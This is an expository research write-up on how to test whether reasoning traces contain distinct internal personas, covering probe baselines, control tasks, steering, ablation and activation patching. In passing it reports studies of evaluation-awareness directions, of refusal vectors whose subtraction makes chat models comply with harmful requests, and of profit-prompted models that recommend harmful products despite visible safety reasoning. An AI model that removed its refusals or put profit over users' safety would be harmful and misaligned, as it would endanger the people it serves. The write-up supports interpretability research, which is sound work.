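If 4 of 999 label shuffles match or beat the real score, *p* is 0.005. Shuffling the labels freely breaks every link between labels and activations, including links through topic and position, so beating these shuffles shows only that the segments differ in some way. A persona probe has to beat shuffles done within each problem and position band, which preserve the links through topic and position.

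The shuffled analysis must also repeat any choice of layer, because picking the best of thirty layers raises the score even when there is nothing to find. Noël showed this with published directions for evaluation awareness, which earlier researchers had scored by how far the AUC at the best layer was from 0.5. After Noël randomly swapped which half of each training pair counted as positive, the resulting directions still had scores averaging 70% to 116% of the published ones. The equivalent for persona vectors is to randomly swap which response in each pair counts as showing the trait.

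Noël also found that the wording of the training prompts strongly influenced the directions. Two directions built from the same wording but different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while pairs built from different wordings averaged only 0.37. A single vector for "critical" might reflect one system prompt more than criticism, so researchers should test vectors from several wordings.

### Control tasks

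A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns each word a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. The activations can't contain these invented labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

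| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have achieved its score mostly by memorising. Selectivity also affects the choice of layer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

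Researchers could randomly assign a persona to each opening word, so that every segment starting with "Wait" is labeled persona A and every segment starting with "So" is labeled persona B. If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns the judge's, its success with the judge's labels may come from recognizing opening words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this way of building them. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either, so memorisation is the ideal strategy only for the control task. The objection applies here too, since real critic and planner segments both sometimes contain "So". It is safer to treat the control score as a warning about what the probe can memorise than to subtract it from the real score and attribute the rest to persona.

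### Writing and reading

A model computes each token's activations from its weights and the text so far, and chance affects only which token it picks next. Replaying a finished trace through the model that wrote it, with the same prompt and settings, therefore reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding errors. This makes replay a convenient way to collect the activations from writing, but replay can't distinguish a persona the model adopts while writing from one it merely recognises while reading.

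A reader model, like the one Kim and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1's traces, can show how much of the separation comes from the text. In a segment-level test, researchers would train one probe on the writer's activations and another on the reader's, with the same labels and controls.

If the writer's and reader's probes do equally well, the text is enough to explain the separation. This wouldn't prove that the writer lacks personas, because a simulated critic would presumably write like a critic. If the writer's probe does better, the writer's activations contain information about the labels that the reader didn't extract from the text. The reader should be similar to the writer in size and training, or its probe might do worse because the reader is a weaker model.

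A small experiment on sycophancy made this comparison. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty for answers that a judge model considered deferential. The judge's scores fell, but the answers' average projection onto a sycophancy vector rose by 0.29. When the original model read the same answers, the average projection rose by 0.32. The rise therefore came from the text the trained model wrote, not from a change in how it processed text.

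### Before the first word

A shift in activations just before a new voice starts would be stronger evidence, because none of that voice's text is in the context yet. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such shifts in a distilled R1 model. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns shared features for two models, on that model and its base model. They cut traces off right before "wait" and estimated how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of that word.

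Features that raised the word's probability mostly appeared in passages of backtracking and self-checking. Those that lowered it appeared in more varied passages, including ones where the model restarts from an earlier step, expresses uncertainty or wraps up. So the activations already differ in relevant ways before the word appears.

Some difference between the segments' activations is unavoidable, because the activation before a word has to contain whatever makes the model choose that word. When Troitskii and colleagues amplified features that promote "wait", many of them made the model produce little more than the same word repeated. Those features may represent only the next word, not the persona.

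Low confidence is another possible explanation. *On the Interplay* built a direction from the models' own confidence ratings in three models with 32 billion parameters. Adding this direction right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or similar by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36 to 0.42.

A better test would stop traces at many points, generate 50 continuations from each, and have a judge label the voice that follows. Identical text produces identical activations, so the activation at each point can determine only how likely each voice is to come next. If a critic follows 40 times at one point and 10 times at another, the activation at the first point should project further towards disagreeableness. The projection would support a persona only if it predicted these frequencies better than the model's confidence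 and its probability of writing "Wait" do.

### What can hide a real difference

Strict controls make false positives less likely, but they don't help detect personas that the method misses. Errors in the judge's labels can shrink the measured difference between personas by a third or more, and a badly chosen layer can make a real difference undetectable.

Averaging over a segment can also dilute a signal. If a critical attitude shows up in only 5 of a segment's 100 tokens, the average shifts by one-twentieth of the difference at those tokens. The choice of token mattered in haliseker's experiment, where the AUC for predicting a switch rose from 0.571 at the prompt to 0.702 at the end of the trace.

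A linear probe misses any distinction that isn't encoded linearly. Suppose a critic's segments have activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while a planner's have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets of segments average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every critic segment and −1 for every planner segment. In haliseker's experiment, a nonlinear probe still reached an AUC of 0.672 on held-out dilemmas after centring, compared with 0.54 for the linear one. However, Hewitt and Liang's results show that flexible probes memorise more easily and need stricter controls.

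A probe for "critic" could also fail if the model represents speakers only relative to one another, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could look for this by checking whether a turn's activations resemble those from the same speaker's previous turn more than those from the other speaker's turn in between.

### Testing the method on known speakers

A positive control for personas needs text with known speakers, such as debate transcripts without the names. Researchers can run a debate through the model and check whether a probe recovers the speakers. This is a relatively easy test, since debaters differ in opinions and vocabulary, and the model is reading the text rather than generating it.

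The dialogues that Kim and colleagues generated for fine-tuning are closer to a reasoning trace. In one, an extraverted mathematician who likes arithmetic shortcuts works with an analytical engineer who cares about efficient steps. Both do similar arithmetic, so it is harder to tell them apart by topic than it is to tell apart the speakers in a debate.

Researchers would have to remove the persona descriptions and turn labels before measuring, or the probe could identify the speaker from them. Having the tested model write new dialogues of this kind would also help, because Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the existing ones and any other model would be processing text it didn't write.

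The single-voice solutions to the same puzzles can serve as a negative control. If researchers randomly divide each solution between two imaginary speakers and the method still reports two personas, the method is flawed.

### One test that combines the controls

Nobody appears to have run all these controls together on the personas in a reasoning trace. A full test for one trait, disagreeableness, could go as follows.

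1. *Fix the rules.* Researchers choose an open-weight reasoning model and decide in advance what would count as a meaningful effect. They use a separate set of problems to choose the layer.
2. *Label the traces.* The model writes several traces for each of at least 1,000 problems. A fixed rule splits them into segments. One judge labels the voice of each segment and another labels its activity, without seeing the first judge's labels.
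3. *Find the directions.* The researchers build disagreeableness vectors from ordinary answers, using several prompt wordings, and build more from the model's reasoning under instructions to be critical or trusting. They also train a new probe on labelled segments from another set of problems.
4. *Match the segments.* From each problem, they take one critic segment and one planner segment that come from the same tenth of a trace, perform the same activity and have similar opening words. The two can come from different traces.
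5. *Score the pairs.* The score is the percentage of pairs in which the critic's segment projects further towards disagreeableness. Chance is 50%.
6. *Run the baselines.* The same pairs go to a word-count classifier, a reader model, and vectors built from randomly swapped labels. The researchers also repeat the scoring after deleting the opening words and after paraphrasing the segments.
7. *Run the positive control.* The tested model writes dialogues between mildly critical and mildly trusting speakers. The researchers remove the labels and have the judge identify the voices again, so that the control includes the judge's mistakes. They then repeat steps 4 and 5.

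With one pair from each of 1,000 problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. Suppose the researchers decided beforehand that 60% would be the smallest meaningful score. The main outcomes would then be:

| Positive control | Trait vectors on the traces | New probe on the traces | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
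| 75% | 68%, above all baselines | 72% | The voices differ along the expected trait direction |
| 75% | 51% | 70%, above all baselines | The voices differ, but not along the named trait |
| 75% | 68%, same as the reader model | 72%, same as the reader model | The text is enough to explain the separation |
| 52% | 51% | 51% | The method can't detect personas of this strength |
| 75% | 51% | 51% | No |

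In the last row, the interval for the traces is about 48% to 54%, which excludes 60%, while the same method detects known speakers of similar strength. The answer would then be no for linear differences in disagreeableness of at least that size, in that model and at the chosen layer. If the critic and the planner never did the same activity at the same stage, there would be no pairs to score, and the question would remain unanswered.

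## Does steering along a direction show that the model uses it as a persona?

A direction can correlate with a persona without helping to produce it, and researchers usually use steering to test whether it has a causal role. If they add a disagreeableness vector to a model's activations and the planner persona starts finding fault with everything, adding the vector helped cause that behavior.

A steered run has to be compared with an unsteered run on the same prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that adds α times the vector at every token, always picks the most probable next token, and repeats the run with α = 0. Since the choice of tokens isn't random, any difference in the text comes from the vector. An average over many prompts can still hide failures on individual ones. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, all seven types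 of prompt tested for building vectors worked on average, but steering often had the opposite of the desired effect on individual samples.

Even if steering along a direction cleanly produces a persona's voice, this shows only that the direction can produce it. The model may not use that direction when the voice arises unprompted, and other directions might work just as well.

### Adding, removing and swapping

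Each of these conclusions needs its own intervention.

| Conclusion | Intervention | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction can produce the voice | Add the direction where the voice is absent | The voice appears |
| The model uses the direction when the voice arises by itself | Remove the direction where the voice is present, or swap in its value from another segment | The voice fades or changes |
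| It is the only such direction | Search for other vectors that produce the voice | Every vector that works shares this component |

Kim and colleagues improved accuracy by amplifying their "Oh!" feature, which is evidence from adding a direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that such evidence can be misleading. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark but could switch on when an intervention pushed activations out of their usual range. Liu and Chen then trained directions to change the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect through these pathways, which the model doesn't use on the benchmark's ordinary prompts.

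Interventions relied on hidden pathways much less often in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, for directions deliberately kept away from the main signal. Persona vectors aren't trained to change the output, so they are probably less likely to work through a hidden pathway, although large steering strengths still make this more likely.

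Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists directional ablation alongside addition as a popular method. It subtracts an activation's whole component along the direction:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v̂*) *v̂*

Here *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. In the price example, the sceptical direction was (3, 4), so *v̂* is (0.6, 0.8). The objecting paragraph had the activation (2, 6) and a projection of 6. Ablation changes the activation to (−1.6, 1.2), which has a projection of 0. But the trusting paragraph had a projection of 3, so 0 may be abnormally low even for a trusting passage. A gentler test is to lower the objecting paragraph's projection to 3, which gives (0.2, 3.6).

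Research on refusal provides good evidence from both adding and subtracting a direction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors that make chat models refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when subtracted. The models refused harmful requests without steering, so the fact that subtraction stopped them suggests that those refusals depended on something along that direction.

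The result is harder to interpret when the behaviour survives the removal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may implement the same behaviour, in which case another can take over when one is removed. It recommends showing that restoring an internal state brings the behaviour back, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that both effects carry over to new examples.

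### Can steering ever single out one direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't. Let *o* be the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token. For a small steering strength α, adding a vector *v* changes them approximately as follows:

*o*(*a* + α*v*) ≈ *o*(*a*) + α*Jv*

The matrix *J* records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Some directions *v*₀ may have no effect on the logits, so that *Jv*₀ = 0. These form the null space of *J*. For any such direction,

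*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

So *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer the model identically. Because *v*₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Testing more prompts won't distinguish them if *v*₀ has no effect on any prompt.

The algebra is correct, but its importance depends on the size of the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the effective rank of Llama-3.1-8B at 57 out of 4,096 dimensions, which would leave 4,039 dimensions without any effect. But they based this estimate on how activations vary across prompts, and steering along a direction can affect the output even if activations rarely vary along it. Half of Liu and Chen's planted units responded to such directions.

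Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two chat models. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one, then compared the trait scores of texts steered with the original and perturbed vectors. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But each perturbed vector still contains all of the original, so the result may only mean that steering tolerates some noise.

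They also compared two vectors for the same trait, one computed as a difference in means and the other as the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the scores differed by only 0.19.

### Did the vectors do anything?

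The two vectors in a pair could also have equal effects because neither has any effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath give no scores for unsteered text for these pairs, so their comparison can't rule this out.

Suppose both sentiment vectors have length 1 and each raises the sentiment score by *E*. The second vector can be split into a part along the first and a part perpendicular to it, and for small changes the effects of the two parts add up. The part along the first contributes −0.54*E*, so the perpendicular part must contribute +1.54*E*. The perpendicular part has a length of only 0.84, so per unit of length it would have to raise the score almost twice as much as the first vector does. No such coincidence is needed if *E* is close to zero, which makes that a serious possibility.

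The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because an axis of greatest spread has no preferred direction. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so the researchers evidently didn't flip the components' signs to match the traits. If the vectors had strong effects, we would expect some of the ten components to push the trait the wrong way and produce a large difference in scores, but none did.

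In a version of the experiment with three traits and word-based scoring, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the random perpendicular vector alone. The resulting texts scored 96% to 101% as high on the trait as those steered with the trait vector, so the trait vector probably wasn't adding much of the trait.

One appendix does compare logits with an unsteered run. The supposedly equivalent perturbation moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering did. So the steering vectors changed the output, but so did the perturbations, which would have had no effect if they lay in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the effect of a random vector to turbulence, which has energy but no consistent direction. This is plausible, but it means that the output changed in a way the trait scores didn't detect.

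A better test would start from vectors with a large measured effect, such as Feng and colleagues' vector for carelessness.

Cheng and colleagues provide firmer evidence that several directions can have the same effect. They obtained refusal vectors in three ways, one from a difference in means and two by training, and measured their effects against unsteered runs. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. These sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set found for one vector could carry most of another's effect. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

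The same could be true of a critic's voice. Two "critical" vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.2 might affect the same later computation, so their low similarity wouldn't show that the model has two kinds of critic. A successful steering test also wouldn't show that either vector is the only direction for criticism.

### Reading is a different use

The null-space argument is about a vector's effect on the output, so it doesn't make measurements arbitrary when researchers only project activations onto the vector, which leaves the output unchanged. Two vectors that steer identically may give very different projections, and researchers can check those projections against labels.

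Suppose activations have two numbers and later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) then has the same effect. But take a planner's segment at (2, 5) and a critic's at (4, 1):

| Vector | Planner's projection | Critic's projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The two vectors put the segments in opposite orders. A successful steering test therefore doesn't validate a vector as a detector of personas.

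### When the voice and the choice part ways

Steering experiments usually score the model's text, but a model can sound different without acting differently. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both the text and the model's decisions. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from responses to 50 moral dilemmas, under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. They added the vector at layer 20 while the model played six economic games, giving a decision and a short justification each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each response was and separately extracted the decision. They built a forgiveness vector the same way and tested it in eight other scenarios.

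| Vector and game | Change in steering strength | Rating of the text | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, Dictator Game (share $100) | 0 to 3 | Rises | Average gift rises from $15 to $55 |
| Altruism, Apology Game (compensate a victim) | 0 to 5 | Triples | Offer rises by 50% |
| Forgiveness, Trust Game (invest with someone who kept everything last time) | Upwards | Rises | Becomes less forgiving |

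The first result is good evidence that the altruism vector affects decisions as well as wording. In the Trust Game, the model steered towards forgiveness wrote about carefully "rebuilding confidence" and sent small amounts of around $30. The unsteered model more often wrote sympathetically about the other player's difficulties and discussed what it could gain by investing.

The way Sun and Zhang built the vector may explain the split. Their instructions told the model what its responses "should emphasize", such as second chances, so the vector may partly represent writing about forgiveness. A critic vector built from similar instructions could fill a trace with objections without helping the model find more errors.

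Subtracting the altruism vector had weak effects, and at strengths below −2 it increased the offers in two games. If the model's ordinary generosity depended on this direction, we would expect subtraction to lower the offers. But strongly adding or subtracting the vector made the responses less coherent, so the increase may be a side effect of disturbing the model.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other players. These shifted its predictions about others more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did, so the model's own traits and the traits it attributes to others have partly separate directions. If a planner in a trace anticipates an objection, the model might represent the objector as someone else, and a vector for the model's own disagreeableness could miss the objector.

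*Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports that a model can speak fully as a persona while its behaviour doesn't change at all.

Petrova and Burden tested models told to maximise profit. The models weighed safety against profit in their visible reasoning but still recommended harmful products. In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers traced the recommendation to a persona axis at layer 19 of 48, and three independent ways of constructing the axis converged on the same direction.

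Swapping the content of the written reasoning moved the outcomes about two-thirds as much as swapping the system prompt. A logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activation directly into next-token scores, showed that the bias from the prompt roughly doubled at the point where the model answers. The mechanism appeared in four other models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

Petrova and Burden conclude that the persona alone produces most of the answer, and that the reasoning expresses the values set by the prompt without redirecting the decision. But two-thirds is a large effect for text that only expresses those values. The two findings are compatible if the reasoning text helps keep the persona active, so that replacing the text also weakens the persona. Their May 2026 summary gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how precise the two-thirds figure is.

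A judge model might well split such a trace into a safety advocate and a profit-seeker, even though most of the decision would come from the model's position on one axis, which the prompt had set before either persona appeared in the trace. A trace that reads like a debate is therefore weak evidence that the model has two competing personas.

### Where an assigned persona enters

Another way to study cause and effect is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used it to find where a persona in the system prompt starts to influence a model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, using prompts that assigned it one of 16 identities, such as "a good student" or "a bad student". For most pairs of identities, the prompts differed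 in a single word.

They selected questions that the model answered correctly as one student and incorrectly as the other. They reran the incorrect case, replacing one layer's output with its output from the correct case, and measured how much this restored the right answer. The early MLP layers (1 to 3), which process each token separately, and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) mattered most. In the first MLP layer, replacing the output for only the identity word had nearly the same effect as replacing it for every token.

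This suggests that early layers turn "good" or "bad" into a richer representation, which attention later carries to the place where the model answers. But the effect on the answers was tiny. The model was right only as the good student on 272 questions and only as the bad student on 245, a net difference of 27. Poonia and Jain patched only the questions in the first group. They may have traced how changing one word changes the answer when the model is nearly undecided, which need not involve a character with traits.

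The prompt also ended with "The best answer is", so the model chose a letter without writing any reasoning. Researchers who assign a persona know which word introduced it and have a matching run without it. If a judge identifies a critic after reading a trace, researchers don't have a known word that introduced it, and they would have to create the matching run themselves.

### Swapping a persona between two segments

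One way to do this is to stop a trace where the model sometimes continues as a critic and sometimes as a planner, and keep one continuation of each kind. The two segments then share the same problem, position and preceding text. Researchers would measure the average projection of each segment onto a disagreeableness vector found in other material. They would keep the planner's first sentence, then let the model write the rest while shifting each activation by the difference between the two averages:

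*a*′ = *a* + (*p*_critic − *p*_planner) *v̂*

The critic would get the opposite shift. If the averages are 6 for the critic and 3 for the planner, and *v̂* is again (0.6, 0.8), a planner activation of (5, 0) becomes (6.8, 2.4). Its projection rises from 3 to 6, and the component perpendicular to *v̂* stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, the swap uses a strength that occurs in the model's own traces.

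The first sentence needs the same shift. Otherwise, attention can restore the planner's original persona from the earlier tokens, as it carried the identity word's influence forward in Poonia and Jain's experiment.

The researchers would then compare the new text with a continuation generated from the same point without the shift. One judge would rate the voice and another would label the activity, and neither would know which text had the shift. A program would check the final answer.

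To interpret the size of the effect, researchers also need to test a full swap, which adds the entire difference between the two segments' average activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up, so if the persona component makes the text 3 points more critical and the rest of the difference makes it 2 points less critical, the full swap makes it only 1 point more critical. In the paper's running example, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved a small model's verdict on a film about three times as far as swapping the whole state. Most cases where a part had a larger effect than the whole disappeared when training no longer rewarded larger effects. So a component that has a larger effect than the full swap isn't especially good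 evidence for a persona, and researchers shouldn't tune the vector to change the voice as much as possible.

| What follows the swapped component | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the voice | The direction controls tone |
| The voice and the activity | Character and checking are tied together along this direction |
| The activity or the correctness, but not the voice | The direction controls checking without a persona |
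| Nothing, although the full swap changes the voice | Other directions carry the persona |
| Nothing, even with the full swap | The persona depends on earlier tokens, or average activations are too crude to carry it |

Swapping components between two critics should change very little. Shifting the activations by the same amount along directions built from randomly chosen groups of segments would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the voice.

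Correct answers need to be counted separately for problems the model originally got right and problems it originally got wrong. If a more critical planner corrects 20 wrong answers and changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, overall accuracy stays the same even though the swap changed 40 answers.
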